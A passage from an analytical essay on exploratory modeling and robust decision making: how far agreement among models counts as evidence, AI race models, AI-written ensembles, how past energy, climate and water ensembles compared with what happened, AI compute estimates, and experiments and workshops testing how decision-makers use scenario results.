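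In 1993, the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober objected to treating agreement among models as evidence in itself. If one model in a set is known to be true, anything that all of them imply must also be true. But if every model is false, or nobody knows whether any is true, they saw no reason to count agreement alone as evidence, since the models might agree because they share an assumption. They also doubted that anyone had explained what it means for such models to be independent.

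Levins replied that the models share a common core and differ in their other parts. If a result follows from the core combined with every reasonable version of those parts, it depends only on the core, and scientists can then look for evidence about the core. This is a good reply, but it makes the original claim more modest. Agreement among the models shows which assumptions a result doesn't need, but the reason to believe the result has to come from other evidence.

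In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker examined what agreement among climate models shows. If the models agree on a prediction, and scientists have good reason to think at least one of them is right about it, then the prediction is likely to be true. Agreement could also raise scientists' confidence if the models were much more likely to agree on the prediction when it was true than when it was false. Parker argued that scientists had not shown that the climate ensembles of the time met these conditions. Her argument was about what agreement adds, and scientists have other evidence for global warming.

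Shared errors weaken the second argument, as an invented example shows. Suppose a scientist thinks a prediction has a 50 percent chance of being true, and the models have a 90 percent chance of agreeing on it if it is true. If they have only a 30 percent chance of agreeing on it when it is false, their agreement should raise her confidence to 75 percent. But if a shared flaw increases that 30 percent chance to 80 percent, their agreement should raise her confidence to only 53 percent.

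### AI race models as an ensemble

The published AI race models are an ensemble of opportunity too. Researchers write up the games that interest them and that they can solve, and they borrow from each other, as Emery-Xu and colleagues did from Armstrong and colleagues. In most of the games, two players choose their best responses to each other, and whoever reaches a single finish line first wins.

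In both of those models, greater enmity never makes a race safer. Levins's reply implies that this agreement shows the finding doesn't depend on the rule that the higher score always wins, because only one model has that rule. The agreement can't show that the finding would hold without equilibrium play or a single winner, because both models assume them. People playing a race game for money did not follow the predicted equilibrium, so there is reason to doubt the shared assumption of equilibrium play.

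A policy can also look best in every model of a two-player set but be much harder to carry out with more players. If each country independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping an agreement to slow down, the chance that all of them keep it is 81 percent with two countries and 53 percent with six.

Climate scientists can also catch errors that their models share, because they can compare the models with the real climate. That is how they identified the hot models. They have also found that observed sea surface temperature trends in the tropical Pacific and the Southern Ocean are at the edge of the CMIP6 range or outside it, as Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) report in *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*. Race modelers have no record of finished races to compare their models with, so if most of the models exaggerated the danger of racing,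 an analyst could not discover the error this way and would have no comparable grounds for giving them less weight.

Race modelers can still test parts of their models. Climate scientists sometimes check how well a model simulates a process, such as the winds that bring rain, as well as the final result. Similarly, researchers can observe how people respond to a rival's last move, or measure how quickly one AI developer catches up with another. Such evidence could rule out some assumptions about behavior, although it would not show what happens at the end of a race.

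The best argument for running several race models despite all this is that disagreement between models is informative even when they aren't independent. If two closely related models lead to opposite recommendations, something in the small difference between them matters to the decision. The race models gave conflicting answers about whether a worse disaster would make rivals more careful, and the conflict came from an assumption about how rivals respond to restraint. Someone with only one of those models would have had no reason to look for that assumption. An incomplete set of models can therefore reveal that a conclusion is fragile, but it can't establish that one is robust.

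### Models that AI systems build

Climate groups share so much code partly because building another model used to take a long time. AI has made part of that work much faster and cheaper. *An Ocean Model Ported by a Large Language Model* (2026) describes how experts directed Claude Code, an AI coding agent, to translate a full ocean and sea-ice model from Fortran, an older language, into C++. In *AI and climate modeling update*, Gavin Schmidt (2026) reports that AI agents can now quickly do such translations, which had taken some groups years and millions of dollars.

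However, a translation is meant to be a copy. *FESOM2-JAX v1.0* (2026), which presents another translation of the same ocean model, reports that the translation closely reproduces the original's climate from 1958 to 2019. Including both versions in an ensemble, rather than just one, would therefore add almost no variety.

AI emulators, which learn to imitate a slower model or a record of past weather, are another way to enlarge an ensemble with little compute. Schmidt writes that they work well in the conditions they were designed for. When researchers uniformly raised the ocean temperature, the emulators' responses differed widely and were mostly unreliable. Exploratory modeling often needs results for unfamiliar conditions like these.

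AI can also help write new models. Pei, Lipovetzky and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.2 Instant turn verbal descriptions of a problem into Python programs ready for exploratory modeling. In the lake problem, for example, ChatGPT can propose how the government, residents and factory owners would each see it. People check and correct its work at every stage. The procedure then merges the chosen perspectives into one model, which is convenient but prevents researchers from comparing rival model structures.

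The researchers tested whether the AI recovered the components in a description they had already written. They chose the Instant version partly because a more deliberate version, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, kept adding components that the description did not mention. These additions were unnecessary complexity for their purpose, but they might be the most useful part of the output for someone worried about unknown unknowns.

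Modelers probably keep to two players and one finish line partly because more complicated games are hard to solve. Programming was never the main obstacle, since a race game is much smaller than an ocean model. With AI to help solve or simulate more complicated games, modelers have less reason to keep to simple ones.

Ten models from one AI system would probably not be independent. Suppose any builder has a 30 percent chance of leaving out some important factor. Ten independent builders would all leave it out about six times in a million. If one AI system wrote all ten models and repeated any omission in each, the chance that all ten would leave it out would still be 30 percent.

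The evidence on language models suggests that their blind spots overlap. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that individual models often repeat themselves on open-ended questions and that different models give similar answers. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines that finding by measuring the variety within each of 15 models separately from the differences between them. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models from different leading labs chose the same wrong answers more often than their individual error patterns would predict.

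Using several AI systems makes their output somewhat more varied. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) measured the similarity of programs that language models wrote for the same tasks. In C++, the average similarity was 0.76 for programs by the same model and 0.55 for programs by different models. Varying the prompt was not enough to produce real variety. The researchers also warn that programs with different structures may not differ in deeper ways. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that a group of different models produced more varied ideas than groups of a single model.

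These studies tested answers, programs and ideas rather than race models, but they give an analyst good reason not to treat a batch of AI-written models as independent evidence. She can get more from the AI by telling it which shared assumption to drop. She might ask for a race with six players, or one in which the leader's advantage fades and nobody finishes first, and then check that the new model differs in that respect. If the policy fails in the new model, she has learned something important, whoever wrote the code. If it still works, it doesn't depend on that assumption, but every model will still leave out anything that she and the AI both overlook.

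## Whether past ensembles contained what happened

Critics say that exploratory modeling misses whatever its builders failed to think of. Nobody can check this against an AI race, because none has finished. But planners in energy, climate and water published ranges ten to twenty-five years ago, and some of these can now be compared with what happened.

An ensemble can miss the real outcome because an input goes outside the range analysts gave it, because analysts left out a factor they knew about, or because something happens that nobody had imagined. Wider ranges help only when the input is already in the model.

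### Solar power became cheap too fast

*Empirically Grounded Technology Forecasts and the Energy Transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections came from the large models that inform climate policy. The average projection was a fall of 2.6 percent a year, and none reached 6 percent. Costs actually fell by about 15 percent a year. Over the decade, the average projection implies a fall of 23 percent and the steepest a fall of less than 46 percent, while the actual fall was about 80 percent.

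Even if an analyst in 2010 had taken her range for solar power from the entire published literature, none of her runs would have included what happened over the next decade. Modelers had also set minimum costs for solar, and real costs later fell below them. Similarly, the International Energy Agency's main scenarios showed yearly installations leveling off in edition after edition, but actual installations kept growing.

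The price record was a better guide than the models. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) estimates that solar module prices fell about 10 percent a year over the long run, or 65 percent over a decade. That is still less than the actual fall, but an analyst who had set her range around the historical rate could easily have included it.

### Emissions stayed in range through a pandemic

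Global emissions are the best example for defenders of exploratory modeling. In 2000 the IPCC published emissions scenarios for the coming century and chose six as illustrations. In those six, carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry ranged from about 8.0 to 9.7 billion tonnes of carbon in 2010, when the world emitted about 9.1, and from about 9.0 to 12.1 in 2020, when it emitted about 9.5. *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions for IPCC reports* (Pedersen et al., 2021) compared four generations of scenarios with the record since 1990 and found that emissions had stayed close to the middle scenarios in each.

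For a time, it seemed that the range might be too low. Raupach, Marland and colleagues (2007) reported in *Global and regional drivers of accelerating CO2 emissions* that emissions had grown by more than 3 percent a year from 2000 to 2004, faster than in the most fossil-intensive of the IPCC's scenarios. Manning and colleagues (2010) replied in *Misrepresentation of the IPCC CO2 emission scenarios* that this comparison used averages over groups of scenarios, and that recent trends were within the range of the individual scenarios. Whether emissions had left the range therefore depended partly on how researchers summarized the ensemble.

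None of the six scenarios included the pandemic that cut emissions by about 5 percent in 2020. Total emissions still stayed within the scenarios' range, because the model had a variable for emissions and the drop was small compared with that range. Emissions also change slowly, since they come from power stations, vehicles and buildings that last for decades. Nothing comparable slows changes in the cost of a new technology such as solar panels, and the inputs to an AI race model are more like that cost than like emissions.

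### A river below its averages

The Colorado River is harder to score. *Managing the Colorado River for an Uncertain Future* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that managers had historically operated the river's two largest reservoirs as if future flows would resemble past ones, although most climate scientists expected lower and more variable flows. The Bureau of Reclamation's 2012 Basin Study went further by combining four water supply scenarios with six demand scenarios.

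Three of the supply scenarios drew on measured flows or on older flows reconstructed from tree rings, and the fourth used climate models. Their average flows ranged from 13.7 million acre-feet a year, in the climate-model scenario, to 15.0 million. Since 2012 the river has carried roughly 12 million a year, below all four averages. But each scenario contained many sequences of wet and dry years, some drier than what followed. The full ensemble therefore covered what happened, though a planner who considered only the four averages would have missed it.

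Counting futures would have made this worse. Only 112 of the study's 1,959 flow sequences came from climate models, the scenario with the lowest average flow, so pooling all the sequences would have given that scenario a weight of about 6 percent.

Demand rose in all six scenarios, but actual water use in the lower basin has fallen. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the study estimated how much water users would want if it were plentiful, and many of them used less because of shortages or because governments paid them to.

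A range with probabilities attached is easier to check. Wang and colleagues show the official January 2020 forecast of that year's flow into Lake Powell, which ran from 6.4 to 12.8 million acre-feet, with about a 10 percent chance of a result below that range and about a 10 percent chance of one above it. The inflow turned out to be about 5.9 million. Forecasters expect to miss such a range one year in five, so a single miss is only weak evidence that their ranges are too narrow, though twenty years of misses would be strong evidence. Exploratory ranges carry no stated chance of a miss, so the analyst doesn't have to claim knowledge she lacks, but no record of hits and misses can show that her ranges are too narrow by her own standard.

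### A factor left out, and one nobody knew about

The IPCC's 2007 sea level projections omitted a factor that modelers knew about. The IPCC projected a rise of 0.18 to 0.59 meters by the 2090s, and said that this excluded rapid changes in ice sheet flow because scientists did not yet understand them well enough to model. Its next report included an estimate of these changes, and the top of the "likely" range under very high emissions was 0.98 meters by 2100. Part of the increase came from differences in the emissions scenarios and end dates the two reports used. Still, a coastal planner who had sampled evenly from 0.18 to 0.59 meters would have explored a range that the IPCC had said was incomplete.

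The ozone hole is closer to a true unknown unknown. By the early 1980s scientists had known for years that chlorine from refrigerants and spray cans could destroy ozone, and in 1984 the US National Research Council projected an eventual global loss of about 2 to 4 percent. The next year Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* that October ozone over their Antarctic station had already fallen by about a third. The models covered reactions between gases, but nobody had asked for them to include the reactions on the surfaces of icy cloud particles that turned out to be responsible.

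These cases cannot establish how often ensembles fail, because people are more likely to write about memorable failures. They show that the failure the critics describe has happened, even to well-funded groups working with good physics.

### Testing for the effect without knowing the cause

Defenders have a good answer to part of this, which is that a planner can find out whether her system survives a failure without foreseeing its cause. Suppose a city receives 100 units of water a year, uses 80, and has 120 in storage. If the supply halves, the city is short by 30 units a year and its storage lasts four years, whether the cause is drought, a cracked aqueduct or a lawsuit. Similarly, someone in 1980 could have asked, without knowing anything about clouds, what a one-third loss of ozone would do to crops and skin cancer rates.

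But an ensemble can contain what happened only if the model includes the affected variable. Many ozone models of the time represented the whole globe as a single average column of air, so no setting could produce a hole over one continent.

The cause can also matter because it affects more than one variable. The University of Arizona's *Colorado River Conversations Project Scenario Planning Workshops Summary* includes a storyline in which years of extreme rain damage the dams, managers release stored water to protect them, and drought then arrives when the reservoirs are less than half full. If the imaginary city began its drought with half its storage, the city would last two years instead of four. An analyst who halved the supply but didn't change the starting storage would overestimate how long the city could last.

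An AI race model with no variable for theft can still represent some of its effects, since the analyst can set the leader's advantage to zero. But here too, the result depends on how the lead was lost. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, at the highest enmity, a leader with a capability of 0.9 can choose a safety level of 0.8 against a laggard at 0.1 and still win, which leaves a 20 percent chance of disaster. If the laggard steals the leader's technology and both sides know it, they are level, both drop all precautions, and disaster is certain. If the leader doesn't notice the theft, it still chooses 0.8, and the thief can win with a safety level just below that, so the chance of disaster stays just above 20 percent. An analyst who set the lead to zero would find certain disaster and miss the case of unnoticed theft, because the model assumes that each side's beliefs about the other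 are correct.

Lempert, Popper and Bankes have treated surprise as a problem for strategy more than for prediction. In *Confronting Surprise* (2002), they argued that single forecasts and probability distributions distract planners from information that would help them cope with the unexpected. Their 2003 book compared strategies for the world's economy and environment over a century, and tested them against surprises they deliberately added. Fixed strategies, such as staying on the present course or rushing to cut pollution, had large regret in many futures. A strategy with an environmental milestone that later decision-makers could relax if the cost grew too high had small regret across a much wider range of futures.

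An adaptive strategy of this kind responds to measured pollution and cost, whatever caused them to change, so it can cope with some shocks that nobody anticipated, provided they show up in those measurements early enough to act on. Deliberately adding surprises is a fair test of that ability but a weak test of whether the analysis has left something out, because the people who add them must first think of them. The strategy also needs time to adjust, and there may not be enough in a race. By the time a government learns that a rival has deployed a dangerous system, it may be too late to change course.

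### Searching for what is missing

People are bad at noticing omissions without help. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might fail to start and asked how often each was the cause. People who saw the full diagram attributed about 8 percent of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw the diagram with three branches removed, including the starting and ignition systems. That group should have attributed about 47 percent of failures to "all other problems", which now included the missing causes, but they attributed only 14 percent. Experienced mechanics also underestimated what was missing. A minister reading a list of uncertain inputs and the analyst who wrote it are in much the same position.

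One remedy is a premortem, in which a planning team imagines that its plan has already gone badly wrong and each member writes down why. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tried this with 178 students who were judging a plan for a flu epidemic, and it lowered their confidence in the plan more than listing its drawbacks did. This result doesn't show whether the problems people list in a premortem are the ones that later occur, which is much harder to test.

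Planners can also ask outsiders to imagine worst cases. In the University of Arizona workshops, held between June 2019 and April 2020, 30 people from the basin's states, Tribal Nations and Mexico built scenarios more extreme than ordinary planning considers. Participants listed "nightmare" drivers, and small groups then combined three at a time, using the high and low extreme of each to get eight futures. The organizers developed four of the resulting scenarios into detailed storylines with supporting evidence, such as a sudden swing from wet to dry between 1201 and 1211 found in tree rings.

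The exercise widened the list, which included drought but also the collapse of the legal agreements that divide the river, the loss of any convener all sides consider unbiased, and the failure of California's other water supplies. A simulation of river flows has no variable for most of these. The participants then looked for measures that would help in several storylines, such as reserve supplies and easier transfers of water between users.

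However, the summary's list of key drivers doesn't include a pandemic. Ten months after the first workshop, COVID-19 forced the organizers to hold the last one online. Thirty well-informed people whose task was to imagine disasters had apparently either missed this one or not thought it important enough to keep. This is a small example, and the pandemic was not mainly a water problem, but the omission is a reason to doubt that a hostile scenario exercise, or a team of outside challengers, can show that a list is complete.

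The organizers report that participants were enthusiastic and found preliminary ways to reduce risk, but this doesn't test whether the method finds omissions. A more direct test would remove an important factor from a well-understood model and count how many challenge teams notice. Race modelers could do this with little effort by giving outside teams the RAND game without its list of limitations and seeing which teams ask whether a second accelerating country adds to the danger.

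Wang and colleagues put less weight on completeness. They want the rules for managing the river to include "signposts", points at which managers must reconsider a policy in light of new information. Like the 2003 strategy, signposts help with surprises that develop slowly.

### What AI companies know and others estimate

Race modelers who want realistic ranges have to rely on public data about companies with good reasons to keep secrets. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a natural input because it affects how many rivals can afford to compete and whether inspectors can detect them. Kaplan (2026), writing as Anthropic's chief science officer, said in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that public estimates of the company's training compute have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including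 some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

A warning had come in March 2025, when Willison (2025) quoted a correction by the writer Ethan Mollick. Anthropic had told Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

This could defeat an exploratory study of, for example, a treaty that requires countries to report every training run above 10²⁶ operations. An analyst might rely on public estimates and vary the compute needed for a frontier model from 1 to 10 times that threshold. Frontier runs would have to be reported in every future she tries, but if the real requirement is 0.6 times 10²⁶, countries could train frontier models without reporting them. Running her model more times would not reveal the error, and neither would more outside estimates if they shared it.

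The example is close to current policy. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), on the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports Anthropic's statement that it trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOPs. It also reports a warning from the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss some powerful models. Since June 2026 Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on LessWrong, describes this as bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, since dangerous systems might soon need less computing power than the monitors look for. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the strongest may well have used more.

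Past trends can mislead as badly as public estimates. In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model, before its later training begins, predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluator METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

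At the newer rate, OpenAI's models improve as much in seven months as they did in the previous four years. A modeler at the end of 2025 might have taken the old rate and, to be safe, let it vary from a third of its value to triple. The new rate is more than double the top of that range. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives METR's estimate of the speedup as between four and ten times, so even the low end is above her range. Relying on the long price record would have worked well for an analyst of solar power in 2010, but the same approach would have failed here.

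What went wrong depends on why the trend broke. *gw's Shortform* (2026), by another LessWrong user, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up, applying two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the stall made the old rate too low, and the new rate is too high to last. An outsider could have known about the stall, but not from the trend line. If AI is instead now speeding up its own development, the faster rate could continue or increase. These explanations imply very different races, and a range for the rate of progress should include both until better evidence separates them.

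Pretraining loss also leaves out the known effect of reinforcement learning, which companies use after pretraining to improve their models by rewarding good results on tasks. Radar Digital reports that three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but a lower score, 137 against 149. The evaluation settings varied, so the exact gaps are uncertain. But a race model that measured progress by pretraining loss alone could be run with every possible loss and still miss a rival that pulled ahead by other means.

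Some people have seen better evidence but cannot publish it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the evaluators unusual access, then redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. The evaluators could share their broadest conclusions about risk, but a modeler would also need the numbers behind those conclusions to set a range.

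An analyst without that access can at least widen her range until it includes the point where the policy fails, as Sriver and colleagues did for the port. In the treaty example that point is 10²⁶, so she would extend her range below 10²⁶ even if every public estimate were higher.

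## Experiments and workshops with decision-makers

Every extra range, design or model makes an exploratory study more likely to overwhelm officials, unless analysts can summarize it briefly and accurately. Researchers have tried these methods with volunteers, experts and water managers. Much of their evidence is about whether participants liked the methods, not whether they understood them or made better choices.

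### From thousands of runs to a few conditions

The summary usually comes from scenario discovery, which replaces the database with a description such as "the policy fails if the lead is small and the race is highly decisive". Lempert (2021), in *Decision Support for Wicked Problems*, gives three tests of a good description. Coverage is the share of all failures that the description includes. Density is the share of the futures it includes that are failures. The third test is interpretability, which requires the conditions to be few enough for people to understand.

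Suppose an analyst runs a race model through 1,000 futures, and a disclosure policy fails in 200 of them. She could describe the failures with one, two or three conditions.

| Description of the failures | Futures included | Failures among them | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small lead | 400 | 192 | 96% | 48% |
| Small lead and highly decisive race | 200 | 160 | 80% | 80% |
| Small lead, highly decisive race and weak inspections | 120 | 114 | 57% | 95% |

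An official who remembers the version with two conditions will be wrong about 80 of the 1,000 futures, because the policy fails in 40 futures outside the description and works in 40 inside it. With one condition she would be wrong about 216, nearly always because the policy works when she expects it to fail. With three she would be wrong about 92, mostly failures that the description leaves out. She needs high coverage to know when to watch the policy closely, but density matters more for knowing when to abandon it.

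The analyst decides which version of the description the official sees. A presentation by Lempert (2016) includes curves from a renewable energy policy study that plot coverage against density for descriptions with one, two, three or any number of conditions. The curves show how much coverage or density is lost with each simplification, but someone still has to choose a point on them. Both measures are shares of futures, so they can also change when the analyst samples the ranges differently.

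The Californian water study is a real example. In *Long-Term Water Management Under Climate Uncertainty*, Lempert (2008) reports that the study's three conditions explained 70 percent of the 120 failures. The other 36 or so happened in futures where at least one condition was absent, so a manager watching only for all three together would have had no warning of them.

Some of the error comes from putting a separate limit on each input. Suppose two safety tests each take between 0 and 12 months, sampled evenly and independently, and a policy fails if together they take more than 18 months. The description "both tests take more than 6 months" covers every failure, but the policy succeeds in half of the futures that fit the description. "Both tests take more than 9 months" covers only failures but misses half of them, while a limit on the total time would cover all the failures and nothing else.

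In *Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support*, Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues (2015) ran two experiments to test whether people would accept combined inputs of this kind. Users preferred the extra accuracy and simplicity, but mainly when the inputs were conceptually similar. Adding two delays gives a longer delay, but few people could interpret the sum of a delay and a level of enmity.

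The researchers also interviewed experts about scenarios generated by simulations and scenarios that planners had chosen by judgment. The experts found the planners' scenarios easier to understand and more useful for working out the scope of a problem. They thought the simulation-based scenarios contained more relevant information and were more useful for weighing trade-offs and choosing. The interviews recorded only preferences and perceptions, so they can't show whether anyone made a better decision, but they support the complaint that simulation-based scenarios are harder to follow.

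### What people chose

*Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) measured participants' choices by asking them to recommend a plan for managing a fishery that would balance economic and environmental goals. *Considering the Role of Individual Cognition When Using Scenarios* (Maven's Notebook, 2023) reports how Andrew Parker, one of the researchers, described the experiment. Participants used a computer dashboard to explore possible futures and construct policies. Of the 79 possible combinations of policies, the researchers had identified 18 as having relatively high expected value, and five of those were also robust. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to a display built around either scenarios or forecasts, and only the forecasts came with concrete likelihoods.

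The two groups explored the options in similar ways and were equally likely to find a plan with high expected value. The scenario group chose robust plans significantly more often, largely because its members paid more attention to the worst futures. People in the forecast group were more likely to say they had pictured a single future and planned for it, and having the likelihoods did not appear to help them.

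So people can explore a fairly large set of options without getting lost, at least when researchers build the dashboard for them. It is less clear that the scenario group chose better. A robust plan is better by the standard of RDM, which Lempert helped develop, but someone who cares only about expected value could say the scenarios brought no benefit.

The result also means that an analyst can influence a decision by choosing the display. In a study of an AI race, attention to the worst futures would favor caution if the worst future were a disaster caused by unsafe AI, but speed if it were a hostile rival's victory.

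Parker also warned that a detailed story can seem more likely than it is. A hot and urbanized future can't be more probable than a hot future, but the added detail may make it feel more real. Presenting several scenarios side by side can also suggest that they are equally likely. Readers may therefore assign their own probabilities even when the analyst avoids giving any.

### Water managers with a real plan to make

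The Inland Empire Utilities Agency, the water agency in the Californian study, served about 800,000 people. RAND held four workshops with the agency, and participants included its managers and technical staff, local elected officials, and community members. The first three workshops compared traditional scenarios, probabilistic forecasts, and RDM with scenario discovery. *Presenting Uncertainty About Climate Change to Water-Resource Managers* (Groves, Knopman and colleagues, 2008) documents the methods and observations.

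During the workshops, participants answered surveys about their understanding of the concepts, their willingness to change policy and their views of RDM. Lempert summarizes three of the answers this way.

| Statement | Traditional scenarios | Scenario discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Provides results that can be used in planning | Agree somewhat | Agree strongly |
| Provides information on how to improve the plan | Agree somewhat | Agree somewhat |
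| Is easy to explain to decision-makers | Agree somewhat | Disagree strongly |

The last answer damages the defenders' case most. A manager who attends several workshops may come to understand an analysis, but then has to explain it to a board that did not attend and has less time to spend on it.

The fourth workshop compared ways of presenting RDM. Participants preferred a scatter plot, which shows each future as a point, to a histogram, which shows only how many futures fall at each cost level. They were apparently willing to look at the extra detail. Afterwards, 35 percent said the consequences of bad climate change seemed more serious than before, and 75 percent rated the planners' ability to manage the effects more highly. Support for investing early in water efficiency also rose, and Lempert says the analysis helped the agency decide to make that investment.

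In the same survey, 40 percent of respondents said bad outcomes for the agency now seemed more likely. This may have been reasonable, since they had just learned that their plan was vulnerable to a drier climate. But a person who sees 120 failures in 200 runs could also mistake that for a 60 percent chance of failure, and the survey answers can't separate the two explanations. The workshop also had no comparison group using a different method, so participants might have changed their minds simply because they spent time thinking about climate change.

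Lempert concluded that RDM had shifted views on the problem and the response, but needed more work before policymakers could easily understand it.

There has been little controlled research. Parker's explanation is that few people make decisions of this kind, their time is expensive, and the tasks are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. A literature review by Phadnis (2017) found only three experiments on whether scenario planning influences managers' judgment, all with students. Two of them tested its effect on confidence and reached opposite conclusions. Smith, Kasprzyk and Dilling (2019), in *Testing the potential of Multiobjective Evolutionary Algorithms (MOEAs) with Colorado water managers*, wrote that no study had formally asked practitioners what they thought of the trade-offs that one common family of search algorithms produces. Their own workshop also studied water managers' perceptions.

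Newer work has concentrated on tools. *SCSimulator* (2026) lets companies explore possible supply chains with simulated firms run by language models. According to its discussion, the tool encourages users to consider more perspectives and rely less on rules of thumb, but the user ratings of its displays measure only satisfaction. *Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (2026) comes closer to testing choices, because it had people decide from a set of forecasts whether to shut down a power grid and varied how the display conveyed confidence in the forecasts. Neither paper tests RDM, and nobody appears to have published a controlled trial in 2025 or 2026 of whether RDM improves decisions.

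### When every actor has its own failures

Scenario discovery works best when everyone agrees on what counts as failure. In the Upper Colorado River Basin, hundreds of users can each run short of water under different conditions, and Hadjimichael reports that no single measure captures how the whole system responds to stress.

Suppose ten users each run short in 10 of 100 futures. If they all run short in the same ten, a single description could cover everyone. If each runs short in a different ten, exactly one user runs short in every future. An analyst who defined success as supplying 90 percent of users would then report that the plan always succeeded, while one who defined it as supplying everyone would report that it always failed. Scenario discovery would find nothing under either definition, because it needs both successes and failures to compare.

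Hadjimichael and colleagues developed their storyline framework for this problem. It classifies futures in levels, according to what happens to different users, sectors and the basin as a whole, instead of dividing them into successes and failures on one score. An analyst might first separate the futures in which many users run short of water, then divide those by whether the basin also delivers too little water downstream to Lake Powell. She can then choose a drought from each important class and tell its story, including which users it harms and how.

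This shows harms that an average would hide. But the researchers acknowledge that each additional dimension makes the results harder to convey, and that a few storylines can't represent every user's worst case. The analyst also has to choose which harms define the classes. In an AI race, a verified slowdown might succeed for the leading country but fail for the rival it locks into second place. It might fail differently for a country with no AI developers, which bears the risk of a disaster but has no say in the agreement. Classifying futures only by which of the two rivals won would leave out the third country's failures.

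### Putting rival worldviews into one analysis

Lempert (2025) argues that these methods can repair fractured conversations among experts, decision-makers and the public. Lempert and Turner (2020), in *Engaging Multiple Worldviews With Quantitative Decision Support*, showed how this might work when people disagree about both the problem and how to solve it. They used a version of the lake problem in which economic development would help some townspeople and harm others. Nobody knows where the lake's tipping point is, how much pollution development will cause, or how well different policies will work.

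Lempert and Turner took three worldviews from the cultural theory of risk, which links people's beliefs about nature to their views on how society should be organized. Roughly, egalitarians see nature as fragile, hierarchists think experts and rules can manage it, and individualists trust it to recover. Each worldview had its own assumptions about the lake, goals and preferred kind of regulation. The researchers ran a separate RDM analysis for each worldview, then tested its solutions under the other two worldviews' assumptions about the lake.

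They displayed the results in a "utopia–dystopia matrix". Here is a made-up example for an AI race, with regret in each cell.

| Strategy | World where rivals return restraint | World where rivals race regardless |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional restraint | 0 | 60 |
| Acceleration | 50 | 0 |
| Restraint that ends if a rival breaks it | 10 | 15 |

The zeros are the utopias, in which a strategy is used in the world its supporters expect, and the 60 and the 50 are the dystopias. Each side can keep its beliefs and still see that the third strategy would protect it fairly well if those beliefs turned out to be wrong.

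Lempert and Turner used the matrix to look for a compromise of this kind. The hierarchist and individualist strategies adjusted regulation as pollution changed, but egalitarians preferred a fixed limit. Lempert describes a new policy, designed to be more acceptable to egalitarians, that holds regulation constant until development becomes clean enough. Lempert and Turner then searched for versions of this policy that did well under several worldviews at once.

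This shows that one analysis can contain seriously conflicting assumptions, which a single race model can't do. But no egalitarians took part, and the analysts themselves decided what each group believed in the model, so the study did not test whether real opponents would recognize their own views in it or accept the compromise.

*On Decision-Analytical Support for Wicked Policy Issues* (Linnerooth-Bayer, 2021), a largely favorable commentary, describes a three-year process on landslide risk in a small Italian town, in which real opponents took part. Organizers sorted the views from 43 interviews into three accounts of the problem. In the first, the cause was industry on the mountain, and the preferred response was parks and hiking trails. In the second, the cause was heavier rain, and the preferred response was concrete barriers. The third emphasized the shortage of money and included relocating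 the few homes at highest risk as an option. Participants chose an account, rewrote it to fit their own beliefs, and designed a strategy with technical experts. The groups then negotiated a compromise.

Linnerooth-Bayer thinks Lempert and Turner's method could have helped in that final negotiation, but asks whether its sophistication might keep people from taking part. Linnerooth-Bayer also warns that people who change their preferences during such a process typically change them back when they return to their own organizations. That is a reason to be cautious about the survey at the end of the Inland Empire workshops.

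Someone also has to decide which worldviews to include. Lempert and Turner recognize that facilitators may need to exclude a view that is too far from current science. Scientists can help make that judgment in a lake management problem, but experts on AI disagree about how dangerous the technology is and whether rivals in a race would respect a slowdown, so excluding a view could decide the outcome.

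### Who can challenge the assumptions

Schönwandt, Kahlen and Lichte (2023), in *Value personas based quantitative decision support*, found that such a study can be difficult to check, even for specialists. The three researchers, from the German Aerospace Center, rebuilt Lempert and Turner's analysis with the same parameters for the three worldviews but got significantly different results. Their egalitarian analysis produced a single best strategy, where the original had produced a range. Some hierarchist strategies responded more strongly to current pollution than to warnings of the tipping point, the opposite of the original finding.

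They could not say exactly why. They didn't know the original random seed, the number that determines a program's sequence of random draws, and they used a different optimization package. As in the original, they stopped each search after 10,000 iterations. Their own tests suggested that a search needed at least 20,000 and that not all searches would settle until around 80,000, but they lacked the computing power for that. Some of the strategies in their results may therefore reflect where the search stopped rather than what an egalitarian or a hierarchist would want.

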